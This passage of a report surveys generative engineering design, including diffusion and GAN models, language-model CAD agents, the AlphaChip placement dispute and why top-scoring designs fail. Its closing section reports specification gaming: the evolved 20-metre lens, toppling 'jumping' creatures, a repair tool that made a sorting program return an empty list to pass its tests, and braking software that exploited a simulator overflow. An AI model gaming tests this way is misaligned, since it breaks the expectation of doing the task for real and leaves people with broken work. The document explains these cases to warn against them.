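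*D(x) = p<sub>data</sub>(x) / (p<sub>data</sub>(x) + p<sub>gen</sub>(x))*

Here *p*<sub>data</sub> and *p*<sub>gen</sub> are how common designs like *x* are in the training set and in the generator's output. Where training designs are three times as common as generated ones, *D* is 0.75, and training pushes the generator to produce more of them. If training worked perfectly, each kind of design would be as common in the output as in the training set, and *D* would end at 0.5 everywhere. No term in the formula measures whether a design can carry a load. In a conditional GAN, both networks also receive the desired properties, so it can be used for inverse design.

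A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training takes a real design, adds random noise to it and adjusts a network to estimate the noise. For one coordinate *x*<sub>0</sub> of the design, the noisy value is:

*x = √a · x<sub>0</sub> + √(1 − a) · ε*

The random number *ε* is the noise, and *a* sets how much of the original remains. If the coordinate is 0.80, *a* is 0.25 and *ε* is −0.5, the noisy value is −0.03. A network that estimates the noise correctly recovers 0.80, but an estimate of −0.4 gives 0.63. To make a new design, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time over many steps.

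Wei, Dufour and colleagues (2026), in *Aerodynamic Shape Design Space Exploration with Deep Latent Diffusion Model*, run this process on a short list of numbers that encodes the shape. A second network decodes the list by moving the points of a standard airfoil. The researchers trained the system on as few as 50 airfoils, while earlier models typically needed roughly 1,000. The system can also account for limits, such as a required thickness, as it removes the noise. A formula measures how far the emerging shape breaks a limit, and the slope of the formula gives the direction in which to shift the numbers. Like a penalty in an ordinary search, this doesn't guarantee that designs meet the limit. The limits so far concern only geometry, and the researchers leave performance targets to future work.

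### Why resembling past designs is not enough

Researchers long judged learned design models by how closely their output resembled the training set, a habit borrowed from image generation. Regenwetter, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Statistical Similarity*, show why this fails in engineering. They compare two bicycle frames that most measures would rank as the most similar pair among thousands. Two parts of one frame do not quite connect, and under the same load one frame deflects more than 100 times as much as the other.

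Valid and invalid designs often lie very close together. A frame with a one-millimetre gap may not be a valid frame, whereas a photograph of a face is still good with one misplaced pixel. A model trained on a limited number of examples also tends to generate designs that fall between them. Regenwetter and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem with two valid regions and a forbidden ring between them. They trained two common types of generative model, a GAN and a variational autoencoder, only on valid points, yet 17 percent of the GAN's points and 29 percent of the autoencoder's broke the constraints.

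Designs that closely resemble the training data can still perform poorly. Of three models tested on real bicycle frames, a plain GAN matched the training set best but scored worst on the performance targets. The model that scored best on them had extra training terms for performance and for avoiding invalid frames, and its designs resembled the dataset least overall.

### The EngiBench airfoils

Felten and colleagues applied a basic validity test to their generated airfoils by checking whether the simulator could run on them. They trained three models, generated 50 airfoils from each and repeated the experiment ten times. On average, 30.4 percent of the plain GAN's airfoils failed to simulate, compared with 3.4 percent for a diffusion model and 1.4 percent for BézierGAN. The failures usually occurred during meshing, when the software divides the air around the wing into small cells, often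 because the airfoil's outline had a break in it.

BézierGAN builds smoothness into its variables by forming every outline from Bézier curves, which are smooth by construction. The diffusion model's low failure rate is less impressive because its airfoils were nearly all alike (a problem known as mode collapse), and a model that repeats one workable shape will rarely fail. The plain GAN's result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points.

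An airfoil that simulates may still have far too much drag. On two other problems, Felten and colleagues checked a stated constraint, the limit on how much material a design may use. These are the shares of designs that broke it:

| Model | Beams | Heat conductors |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GAN | 94% | 96% |
| Conditional GAN | 68% | 75% |
| Conditional diffusion model | 99.8% | 100% |

The plain GAN's failures are expected because it isn't given the limit, but the conditional models are given it and still exceed it most of the time. A likely reason is that the stiffest beams use all the metal they are allowed, so a copy that uses even slightly more metal exceeds the limit. Some of the generated beams also had disconnected members.

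The airfoil tests were short demonstrations with standard models, and they don't establish that diffusion models beat GANs in general. *PhysicsBench* (Lee, Jeong and Kang, 2026) ranked 66 models that generate shapes or predict their performance. The best model changed with the amount of training data in six of seven tasks, and no model led in more than one task.

### Training on rejected designs

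A model trained only on valid designs has to infer where the invalid ones begin. *Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data*, by Regenwetter, Giannone and colleagues (2023), proposes training models on both valid and invalid designs. Invalid examples often take no extra work to obtain, because many teams build their datasets by generating designs at random and discarding the ones that fail.

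The simplest version changes the discriminator's task to separating valid training designs from both generated designs and known failures. Suppose a small region of the design space holds ten valid frames and ten generated ones, and the formula weights generated designs and failures by one half each. If the region holds no known failures, the best discriminator's estimate is 10/(5 + 10), or 0.67. With 30 known failures, the estimate falls to 10/(5 + 15 + 10), or 0.33. The generator then does better by moving its designs elsewhere.

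A generator trained this way tends to stay too far from the boundary and produce a narrow range of safe designs. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore developed a second version, in which the discriminator treats generated designs and failures as separate classes and an extra term rewards variety. They compared both versions with a plain GAN on 12 engineering tasks, some of which used constraints from published standards. The table shows the share of invalid designs on five of the tasks.

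| Task | Plain GAN | Failures grouped with generated designs | Separate classes plus variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure vessel | 1.3% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Cantilever beam | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Bicycle frame | 4.8% | 2.9% | 5.5% |
| Car in impact tests | 4.8% | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| Ship hull | 94.0% | 93.5% | 92.1% |

Each method produced significantly fewer invalid designs than the plain GAN in 8 of the 12 tasks. The second method also produced more varied designs in most tasks, including bicycle frames. For bicycle frames, however, its average share of invalid designs was slightly higher than the plain GAN's.

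Adding invalid examples to a model's training data can reduce invalid output more than adding valid ones. On an artificial test problem, a model trained on 1,000 valid and 1,000 invalid points produced 2.0 percent invalid output, while one trained on 16,000 valid points and no invalid ones produced 11.9 percent.

The method helps little when valid designs are hard to find, as with the ship hulls. With 92 percent of hulls invalid, a shipbuilder would need about 13 attempts to get each valid one. That's tolerable if a quick formula can sort them, but not if each check takes days of simulation. The method also depends on which failures were labelled. If nobody tested the bicycle frames for fatigue, the bad examples include none that failed from fatigue, so the model doesn't learn to avoid such frames.

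### Language models that write CAD programs

A GAN for bicycle frames can produce only bicycle frames, but a language model can attempt any part that someone describes. It does this by writing a program for CAD software, and many systems use the Python library CadQuery. A program for a wall bracket might draw a rectangle of 80 by 40 millimetres, extrude it to a thickness of 8 millimetres and cut two bolt holes 60 millimetres apart. An engineer can later change a dimension by editing its number in the program, which is much easier than changing it in a grid of a million cells.

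A program can run without errors and still build the wrong part. Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *GOPR-CAD* that a picture of the result may not reveal the mistake either. In their system, the language model chooses one modelling operation at a time from a fixed set, and ordinary software assembles the operations into a part. On 300 standard parts from a machinists' handbook, 82.7 percent of the results passed their structural test, which checks shape rather than strength.

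*Physics-in-the-Loop* (Berger, Usama and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such parts can carry a load by including finite element analysis in the design loop. The researchers worked with mechanical engineers to write 20 load cases, each with fixed supports, forces and a volume the part must stay within. They varied each case across five sizes and five levels of force, producing 500 problems. The goal was an aluminium part with a safety factor between 2 and 5 that used as little metal as possible, since a part below 2 is too weak and one above 5 is wastefully heavy.

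Four AI agents divide the work. The first plans the part, and the second writes the CadQuery program. The third looks at pictures of the result and runs checks for loose pieces and metal outside the permitted volume. The fourth runs the finite element analysis and reports the safety factor and where the stress is highest. If a check fails, the agents revise the design, up to ten times. They can read the calculated results but cannot alter them. Berger and colleagues tried four language models in these roles, with three runs for each load case.

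For comparison, they also switched off the calculations, leaving the reviewing agents to judge only by appearance. The safety factor was in the target range for 49 of 83 designs (59 percent) with finite element feedback and 6 of 27 (22 percent) without it. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. The shares for individual models, in the table below, can't combine to exactly 49 of 83, so the total may contain an error, but all four models did better with feedback.

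| Model | On target, with / without feedback | Too weak, with / without feedback | Outside the permitted volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% / 14% | 9% / 29% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56% / 25% | 25% / 25% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% / 20% | 0% / 0% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% / 33% | 0% / 17% | 32% |

Without feedback, at least half of each model's designs were too strong, which wastes metal but is the safer mistake. Feedback mostly corrected this. It also eliminated the designs that were too weak from Gemini 3 Pro's output and most of them from Opus 4.5's, but a quarter of Sonnet 4.5's designs were too weak with or without it.

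The violations in the last column are more troubling, because staying inside the permitted volume sounds easier than calculating stress. Berger and colleagues attribute them to the models' limited spatial reasoning. They also varied in size, with Opus 4.5's excess metal averaging 0.3 percent of the permitted volume and Sonnet 4.5's averaging 40 percent. Topology optimisation can't make this mistake, since its grid has no cells outside the permitted volume. The agents' system gives the same limit as an instruction in a prompt, then checks the design against it. Topology optimisation was also quicker, averaging 19 seconds per load case, while a single round of the agents' work took 29. But the agents deliver an editable CAD model, whereas an engineer usually has to redraw the optimiser's result.

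A design that hit the target in this experiment was still far from ready to build. Berger and colleagues leave moving loads, heat, ease of manufacture and cost to later research, and they don't mention fatigue or buckling. The thin upright blade met its stress limit but would buckle under its load. By their measure it has a safety factor of exactly 2, so it would have counted as a success. The four models are also out of date, as Anthropic and Google have since released stronger ones.

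### Newer models

Cui, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PhyCAD*, tested some of the successors on 3,373 load-bearing steel parts. They took existing CAD models, computed the mass, greatest displacement and stress of each under a load of 100 kilonewtons, and removed the dimensions from the description. The language model then had one attempt, without a simulator, to design a part of the same kind that was at most about 10 percent worse on each measure. Claude Opus 5 met all the requirements in 7.3 percent of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 15.5 percent.

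Those figures overstate how dangerous the models are. In one task the stress limit was 4.7 megapascals, while structural steel typically yields at about 250, so a part could exceed the limit tenfold and be in no danger of breaking. The limits also leave little room for extra metal. Opus 5 met the displacement limit in 47 percent of tasks and the stress limit in 50 percent, but met both along with the mass limit in only 8 percent, which suggests that many of its sturdy parts were too heavy. The test is lenient about peak stress, however, because it uses the 99th-percentile stress, which ignores the most heavily stressed one percent of the metal. Leaving out the peaks is reasonable because computed stresses at sharp corners are often exaggerated, but cracks tend to start at such places.

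Cui and colleagues then trained five small open models, with three or four billion parameters each, on parts of the same kind. After learning from example programs, the small models met all the requirements in 22 to 37 percent of tasks. Reinforcement learning with finite element feedback raised this to between 39 and 58 percent. The small models had an advantage over the large ones because they had trained on more than 60,000 similar tasks. But the gain from reinforcement learning shows that simulation can help a model during training as well as during design, since the trained models also had only one attempt and no simulator when tested.

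The scoring of the practice designs mattered a great deal. In the version that worked, a design gets level 0 if the program fails to build a part, 1 if the geometry is wrong, 2 if the part breaks a physical limit and 3 if it meets every requirement. The model makes four designs per task, and training rewards each according to how far its level is above or below the group's average. If the levels are 1, 2, 2 and 3, the average is 2 and the basic rewards are −1, 0, 0 and +1. A bonus or deduction of at most 0.25 then separates the two level 2 designs according to how close each came to meeting the limits, but it is too small to lift a design above one on a higher level.

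When Cui and colleagues removed the levels for one of the small models, it learned to produce a valid part 98 percent of the time, but the share that met all the requirements fell from 21.8 percent before reinforcement learning to 18.8 percent after it. With the levels, the share rose to 39.5 percent. Adding up separate scores has the same weakness as a light penalty, because a good result on one requirement can offset a failure on another.

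Companies such as Neural Concept and Autodesk are adding AI agents to professional design software. *Parametric CAD Bench v3*, by Chen, Xia and Mao (2026) of the company gNucleus AI, tests agents in a similar setup with the free program FreeCAD. In each of its 100 tasks, an agent must build a part from a description, build one and then modify it, or reconstruct one from an engineering drawing. Scores run from 0 to 1 and combine similarity to a reference part with a check of the specified dimensions.

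Of 13 systems in September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 61.0 percent. The next-best models were GPT-6 Astra at 56.9 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 at 56.8 percent. Progress on drawings has been quick. Opus 5.5 averaged 84.7 percent on them, compared with 62.6 percent for Opus 5 in the same agent software. But Opus 5.5 averaged only 39.7 percent on the build-and-modify tasks. Across all systems, 30 percent of attempts scored zero, and every system scored zero on the same five tasks. The averages include partial credit, so 61 percent is not the share of parts that were right. No system produced a perfect part on 85 of the 100 tasks.

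Two of the tasks show why a list of dimensions is a weak specification. One is to design a thin plate with 18 openings, defined by 86 dimensions. Fable 5.1 got every dimension right and scored 0.999, while eight other systems got between 12 and 80 dimensions wrong and scored zero. The other is to design a forked connector with 44 dimensions. Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed all 44 dimension checks, but each scored only 0.42 because the overall geometry did not match the reference. The grader gives no credit for volume if it is off by 1 percent, and Chen and colleagues accept that it may mark down a valid alternative. It also runs no stress analysis, so even a perfect score does not show that the connector would hold.

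## Do generated designs beat the ones people make?

Generated designs often beat human ones on the measure the software optimized, and engineers often get them sooner. There is much less evidence that they perform better in service. A bracket that is lighter in a simulation can still crack after two years in a car, and certifying a design can take years even if generating it took an hour.

### An antenna for three satellites

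NASA's Space Technology 5 mission is the classic success for generative design. A contractor had designed an antenna for the mission's three satellites by hand. *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Hornby, Lohn and Linden, 2011) describes how two programs evolved alternatives. One varied a list of numbers that set the antenna's shape, while the other evolved a branching set of building instructions. The software also simulated random manufacturing errors and scored each antenna by its worse result.

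The team built the best antenna from each program, and both outperformed the contractor's in tests. Then the satellites' orbit changed, which changed the antenna requirements. According to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, a NASA document, the antennas were already in flight-qualification testing by then. The team adjusted the scoring and evolved a new set in less than a month. NASA approved one of the new designs for all three satellites and launched them on 22 March 2006, making the antenna the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

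The evolved antennas that outperformed the contractor's never flew. The mission used another evolved antenna, designed to meet different requirements. It shows that a generated part can pass the same qualification as any other flight hardware, and that a second search takes little effort once the first one works. The ground tests could not show whether the evolved antenna did better in orbit than a conventional one would have.

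### A partition for the A320

The "bionic partition" that Autodesk developed with Airbus is probably the most famous generated part. It is a wall between the seats and the galley of an A320 airliner. It must have a large opening for stretchers and support a fold-down seat with two flight attendants in a crash test at 16 times the force of gravity (16 g).

*Nature-Based Hybrid Computational Geometry System for Optimizing Component Structure* (Nagy, Zhao and Benjamin, 2018) describes software that builds the wall from struts, using a method based on slime mould. Struts can join 48 points, including 4 where the wall meets the aircraft and 16 where it holds the seat. Each point has a weight between 0 and 1. The software joins the point with the highest weight to the heaviest neighbour it can reach in a straight line, then multiplies both weights by a decay factor.

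Suppose points A, B and C have weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and the decay factor is 0.5. The software first joins A to B, which lowers their weights to 0.45 and 0.4. C is now the heaviest and joins A. B is then the heaviest and joins C, completing a triangle. The decay spreads the struts out, because a point that has just gained one becomes less likely to gain another.

A genetic algorithm adjusted the 48 weights, the decay factor and the number of struts. It searched for walls that were light and had few large holes, over 100 generations of 200 designs. Under the simulated load, no part of the wall could move more than 2 mm or carry more than half the permitted stress. From the Pareto front, the team chose the design that just met its goal of halving the weight and had the smallest holes. They then replaced each strut with a fine lattice and printed the wall in metal.

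Nagy and colleagues report that the prototype matched the existing partition's structural performance at half the weight. Airbus (2016) gave the weight saving as 45 percent, or 30 kg. The baseline was the A320's honeycomb-composite wall, and according to Architect's *The Living and Autodesk Apply Bionic Design to an Airbus 320 Partition*, the new wall moved 8 percent less at 9 g. All these figures come from the companies and designers involved. The new wall also used a new alloy and a new manufacturing process, so nobody can tell from these figures how much of the saving came from the search.

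The environmental claims were less careful. Autodesk's *Reimagining the future of air travel* gives a saving of about 30 kg per partition, so the four partitions in a plane would save 120 kg. But it also gives a total saving of up to 500 kg for the four, and its estimate of 166 tonnes of carbon dioxide saved per plane per year uses the larger figure. The same calculation with 120 kg gives about 40 tonnes.

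Autodesk expected the partition could be flying by 2018. In November 2019, it announced that Airbus had given up printing the partition in metal and would instead cast it, using a printed plastic mould and an alloy already qualified for flight. The first cast prototype was still being made. In August 2026, Autodesk Research's *Bionic Partition* still described the original as undergoing 16 g crash tests. There is no sign that either version entered service.

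A different "Bionic Partition", with a smaller weight saving, did become available to airlines. Gavine (2021), in *Airbus installs innovative Bionic Partitions in A320s*, describes a carbon-fibre panel with a honeycomb core that the supplier Bucher developed with Airbus in a little over two years. Bucher puts the weight saving at more than 30 percent, and the panel had to withstand more than 16 g to be approved. Gavine credits ideas from biology and unusual fibre directions, and does not mention generative software.

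### NASA's evolved structures

Ryan McClelland of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center uses Fusion's generative tool to design instrument parts he calls "evolved structures". *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing* (McClelland, 2022) gives a rare direct comparison with human designers, using a bracket for EXCITE, a telescope carried by a balloon. The bracket's natural frequency had to be at least 100 hertz so that the telescope's cooler would not shake it, and its target mass was 0.2 kg.

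A designer and a stress analyst worked on it for two days and went through four versions. With the generative tool, one engineer spent about 30 minutes entering the requirements, and the software ran for about an hour. McClelland compares the results by dividing each bracket's lowest vibration frequency by its mass:

| Bracket | Frequency per mass |
|---|---|
| Third human version | 240 Hz/kg |
| Generated, for machining | 740 Hz/kg |
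| Generated, for 3D printing | 885 Hz/kg |

McClelland bases his claim that the generated brackets were more than three times better on this comparison, but the baseline, the third human version, was unfinished. A bracket that vibrates at 100 hertz and weighs 0.2 kg scores 500 Hz/kg, so the third version, which scored lower, must have missed at least one of those targets. The fourth version met the requirements, but McClelland left it out because a workshop couldn't readily make it. A few more days of human work might have narrowed the gap.

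The same facts strengthen the claim about speed. After two days, two experts still had no bracket that both met the requirements and was easy to make, while the software produced two such brackets in an afternoon. But the comparison covers only one bracket and one pair of engineers, and McClelland advocates the method. He reports similar gains on 20 other applications, but in less detail.

Unlike most such comparisons, this one included physical tests. NASA shook three brackets, and their lowest vibration frequencies were within 3 percent of the predictions. The parts generally failed at loads far higher than predicted. The simulation had ranked the printed design as stronger than the machined one, but the machined bracket was significantly stronger in the tests. McClelland suspects the error came from the data for the printed metals, which were taken from manufacturers' data sheets.

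McClelland's 2022 paper says a part can be ready to make in as little as two hours. His later *Evolved Structures Guide for GSFC Applications* says an experienced user with known requirements needs at least a day to design a simple part and validate it by finite element analysis. Popular Science's *NASA is using AI to help design lighter parts* reports that engineers have used evolved structures in balloon observatories, space weather monitors and space telescopes.

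### Google's chip layouts

A computer chip contains millions of tiny logic circuits and far fewer large blocks, such as memories, which are called macros. Engineers must decide where the macros go before they can lay out the rest. A poor arrangement makes the wires long, crowds them together or delays the signals.

Testing a layout properly takes a long time, so placement software usually relies on an estimate of wire length. For each group of connected points, the software finds the smallest rectangle that contains them and adds its width to its height. For points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 4), the rectangle is 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7. Tschand, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *GenAI for Systems* that this estimate correlates with the layout's final quality but leaves out congestion, signal timing and the power supply.

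In 2021, Google researchers published a reinforcement learning method in *Nature* for placing macros, the large blocks on a computer chip. The software places one block at a time and learns from the score of the finished layout. The researchers reported that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts. If true, this would be one of the strongest results for any generative tool, since the experts were professionals working on real products.

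Other researchers could not check the results in Google's *Nature* paper. Google released code in January 2022, but Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, wrote in slides that the code was insufficient to reproduce the results and that Google had released no dataset with it. The group reimplemented the missing pieces and published *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). Andrew Kahng had written the article that introduced the Google paper in *Nature*, and he later retracted his article.

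Their comparison included simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. It changes a layout at random, for example by swapping two blocks, and keeps every improvement. It also keeps a change that makes the layout worse with this probability:

*P = e<sup>−Δ/T</sup>*

Here Δ is how much a swap worsens the score, and *T* is a "temperature" that falls during the search. If a swap worsens the score by 2, the software accepts it 37 percent of the time when *T* is 2, but only 2 percent when *T* is 0.5. Accepting more of these swaps early on lets the search escape from poor arrangements. Igor Markov's *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) combined the San Diego results with those of another evaluation. He concluded that Google's method was slower and produced worse results than human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software.

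Google's researchers rejected this in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), arguing that the San Diego group never ran the method as *Nature* described it. The group did not train the software on other chips first, so it had no earlier experience to draw on. The group also used a twentieth as many processes to collect training experience and half as many graphics processors, and stopped training too soon. Google's researchers add that the test chips did not represent modern ones.

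These are serious objections, because stopping a learning method's training early makes it look worse than it is. But simulated annealing also improves with more computing. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) strengthened it by running it on many processor threads and concentrating on the runs that were doing best. They also released new public test cases, including versions of one that Google had used. A fair comparison would give each method the same computing resources and enough expert attention to run well, but the two sides have never agreed on one.

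Google's other argument is that it uses the layouts itself. In September 2024, it named the method AlphaChip and released a version pre-trained on earlier designs. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* credits the method with "superhuman" layouts in three generations of the company's AI chips. This is good evidence that the layouts work, and Google has good reason to use the best ones it can get. But nobody can tell from the chips how a rival method would have arranged the same blocks. Patrick Madden, another critic, told Communications of the ACM that Google could settle the matter by running the public benchmarks itself.

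The dispute remains open. Tschand and colleagues accept that learned placement has in some cases approached or exceeded expert quality, but treat reproducibility as unresolved. Other researchers are changing the method. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticizes AlphaChip for needing too many trial layouts and proposes learning what makes a layout good from human experts' work. *EGGPlacer* (2026) instead uses a diffusion model, as others have done, to avoid placing the blocks one by one. Researchers are therefore still trying to match the human experts whom Google reported beating five years ago.

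### Why a win on one problem says little about the next

Even when everyone can run the same public tests, the winner depends on the problem. ShapeBench, the collection of 103 aerodynamic tasks, allows a direct check. Fazliani and colleagues ran up to eight optimisers on tasks in eight categories of shape, from airfoils to cars and combat aircraft, and ranked the optimisers in each setting. They then measured how well the rankings agreed, using Spearman's correlation:

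*ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))*

Here, *n* is the number of optimisers and *d* is the difference between an optimiser's ranks in two settings. Identical rankings give a *ρ* of 1 and reversed rankings give −1. If four optimisers finish first, second, third and fourth on cars but second, fourth, first and third on wings, the squared differences add up to 10 and *ρ* is 0, so the rankings on cars don't help predict the rankings on wings. The average *ρ* across all pairs of settings in ShapeBench was 0.013.

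An average near zero can hide pairs of design problems that favour the same methods. Bayesian optimisation and particle swarm optimisation did best on both the delta wing and a conceptual airliner, but were among the weakest on the combat aircraft. The best result on the combat aircraft came from ShapeEvolve, an optimiser that Fazliani and colleagues built themselves. One language model proposes a shape based on the airflow around earlier ones, and another writes a short program to search nearby shapes. Whether language models appear to beat classical optimisers can therefore depend on which aircraft is tested.

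An optimiser's ranking also depends on how many tests have been run. CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that learns which combinations of changes tend to help, had the worst median rank of seven optimisers after a fifth of the permitted tests, but was tied for third by the end.

ShapeBench gives every optimiser the same number of tests, but the optimisers need very different amounts of computing to choose what to test. These are the processor hours for 1,000 tests:

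| Optimiser | Airfoil | Delta wing | Combat aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | 0.05–0.10 | 0.08 | 688 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 1,100–3,500 | 8.1 | 599 |
| ShapeEvolve | 0.8–1.0 | 3.3 | 385 |

On the airfoil, the particle swarm could run more than ten million tests in the time Bayesian optimisation takes to run 1,000. Comparing methods by number of tests therefore makes Bayesian optimisation look more efficient than it is when each test takes almost no time. On the combat aircraft, where each test takes longer, Bayesian optimisation takes about as much computing time as the other methods. A more useful measure is whichever resource a team is short of, whether that is simulations, processor hours or engineers' time.

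ShapeBench compares optimisers with one another on simulated scores, so it cannot show whether any of them beats a good aerodynamicist. Some of the high scores are not believable, such as those for cars whose low drag came from unrealistic shapes.

### Lighter, sooner, but better in service?

The claim with the most support is that generated designs beat human ones on the stated objective. The evolved antennas beat the contractor's in physical tests, NASA's generated brackets were stiffer for their mass, and a floating wind foundation used 8.1 percent less steel than its human-designed baseline. We should expect this, since the software tries thousands of designs against one measure while a human designer has to consider other requirements too. The size of the gain is less certain, because in most cases the people who made the generated design also chose the baseline.

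There is good evidence that generative tools speed up the design step, but only weak evidence that they speed up whole projects. NASA's bracket took an afternoon, and the second set of antennas took less than a month. But Nagy says in *Bionic Partition* that the partition project took three years to produce a prototype that Airbus could test. Faster search saves little time when most of the delay comes from manufacturing and certification.

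None of these comparisons tracked a generated part and a conventional one for years, counting cracks, repairs and replacements, so none can show that the generated part is better in service. The ST5 antenna and Google's chips show that generated designs can be good enough to use, which is an important but more modest result.

The published record is also likely to be too favourable, because companies rarely announce that a generated part turned out heavier, failed a test or cost too much to make. Suppose 20 teams try a generative tool. Five get a part 40 percent lighter, and the other 15 get nothing useful and go back to their old designs. If only the five publish, readers will see a 40 percent saving every time, although the average across all 20 teams is 10 percent. The A320 partition is unusual because it became famous before anyone knew whether it would fly, so its failure to arrive on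 schedule is visible.

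## Why can the highest-scoring design be a bad one?

A search keeps whichever design scores best, and that design can be bad for two reasons. The specification may leave out something the engineer wanted, or the evaluator may score the design wrongly. The thin upright blade met the bracket's stress limit but would buckle. The formula calculated its stress correctly, but the specification didn't include a buckling requirement. If the formula had underestimated the stress in thin blades, the error would have been in the evaluator.

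An engineer can tell the two apart by building the part and measuring what the score was supposed to predict. If the measurement matches the score and the part is still useless, something is missing from the specification. If the measurement doesn't match, the evaluator is wrong. The remedies differ too. A better stress simulation would have approved the blade again, while extra constraints achieve little if the evaluator miscalculates them. (Some designs deserve their scores and still fail because they have no margin, which is a separate problem.)

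### Missing requirements

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 cases in which evolutionary search surprised the researchers who ran it. In one, a team evolved a lens system that scored twice as well as the two families of designs that another method had previously identified as probably the best. The system met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Nobody had thought to limit the thickness, because no optical engineer would draw such a lens.

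Peter Krcah wanted to evolve simulated creatures, built from blocks, that could jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but sometimes it produced a tall tower that scored well by standing still. Krcah then scored creatures by how high they raised the block that had started lowest, which a motionless tower can't do. Some scores rose nearly tenfold, but the creatures that earned them couldn't jump either. They had a large head on a long thin pole, and they toppled head first so that the foot of the pole swung up into the air.

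A third case involves GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it until it passes a set of tests. Researchers gave it a broken sorting program and tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order.

Researchers call this specification gaming, meaning that a design meets the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Selecting designs by score is enough to cause it, without any cunning. A design can get worse on any quality the score omits without losing points. If a thicker lens improves the image slightly and the score doesn't penalize thickness, the search keeps thickening the lens. Omitted qualities therefore tend to end up at extreme values, well outside the range an engineer would have considered.

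In a 2022 study, Urbina and colleagues showed that drug-design software avoids dangerous molecules only if its scoring penalizes danger.

The cases in the collection can't show how common specification gaming is, because researchers volunteered 90 stories and Lehman and colleagues picked the best. However, they think it is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises its users. They also warn that such surprises look more predictable afterwards than they were at the time. For example, a maximum lens thickness seems an obvious requirement only once you have heard about the 20-metre lens.

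### Errors in the evaluator

In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved control software for the brakes that stop an aircraft when it lands on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software sets the pressure on two drums attached to it. Designs scored well if they put little stress on the aircraft and pilot. Feldt expected slow progress, but solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. These solutions created a force too large for the simulator to store, so the value rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing.

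This happened because the simulator calculated the force incorrectly. Feldt did want gentle braking, so adding to his specification would not have prevented it. The checkerboards in unfiltered topology optimisation come from the same kind of simulation error.

Such errors are far more common with a surrogate. A physics simulator is usually accurate apart from a few bugs and weak spots, whereas a surrogate is slightly wrong about nearly every design. These small errors can mislead a search even if they average to zero.

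### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the option with the best estimate turns out, on average, to be worse than estimated, even when the estimates are unbiased. Suppose two brackets are equally good, and each score is independently one point too high or one point too low with equal probability. The software picks the bracket with the higher score. Both scores are too low one time in four, and in the other three cases the winner's score is a point too high. On average, the winner's score is half a point too high, although the average error across both brackets is zero.

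The same calculation works for any number of candidates. Suppose *N* designs all have the same true value, and each score carries an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation *σ*. The design with the largest error wins, and the average size of that error is:

*σ × ∫ t · N · φ(t) · Φ(t)<sup>N−1</sup> dt*

*φ* is the standard bell curve, and *Φ(t)* is the share of the curve below *t*. Any of the *N* designs could win. For each one, *φ(t)* gives how likely its error is to be *t* standard deviations, and *Φ(t)<sup>N−1</sup>* is the chance that all the other errors are smaller. The integral averages over every possible *t*. For three designs, the result is 0.85*σ*.

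The table shows this for cars that all have a true drag coefficient of 0.300, scored by a surrogate with a 2 percent error. The car with the lowest predicted drag wins, so the winner is the one whose drag the surrogate underestimates most.

| Cars tested | Winner's error | With a 2% error | Winner's predicted drag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5*σ* | 3.1% | 0.291 |
| 1,000 | 3.2*σ* | 6.5% | 0.281 |
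| 10,000 | 3.9*σ* | 7.7% | 0.277 |

A team that tested 1,000 of these cars would typically report a drag reduction of 6.5 percent when there was none. Testing 10,000 would increase that false reduction by only about 1.2 percentage points.

Both assumptions behind the table usually fail. Errors are rarely independent, because a surrogate that underestimates the drag of one car probably does the same for a similar car. An error that all the candidates share can't affect which one wins. If every pair of errors has a correlation of *ρ*, the figures in the table shrink by a factor of √(1 − *ρ*). With a correlation of 0.9, the false saving of 6.5 percent falls to about 2 percent. But the shared error typically makes all 1,000 predictions too high, or all of them too low, by about 1.9 percent, and comparing the cars with one another can't reveal it.

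Real differences between the candidates also weaken the curse, because a clearly better design can win on merit. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their article, give figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced:

| Gap between options | Winner's score too high by | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85*σ* | 33% |
| 1*σ* | 0.54*σ* | 73% |
| 2*σ* | 0.21*σ* | 92% |
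| 3*σ* | 0.07*σ* | 98% |

A mistake in their original simulation had given 0.22*σ* for a gap of 1*σ*, less than half the correct figure. With a 2 percent error, then, the curse is small if the options differ by 4 percent or more. But as a search converges, the remaining candidates tend to become nearly equal, and the errors increasingly determine which one scores highest.

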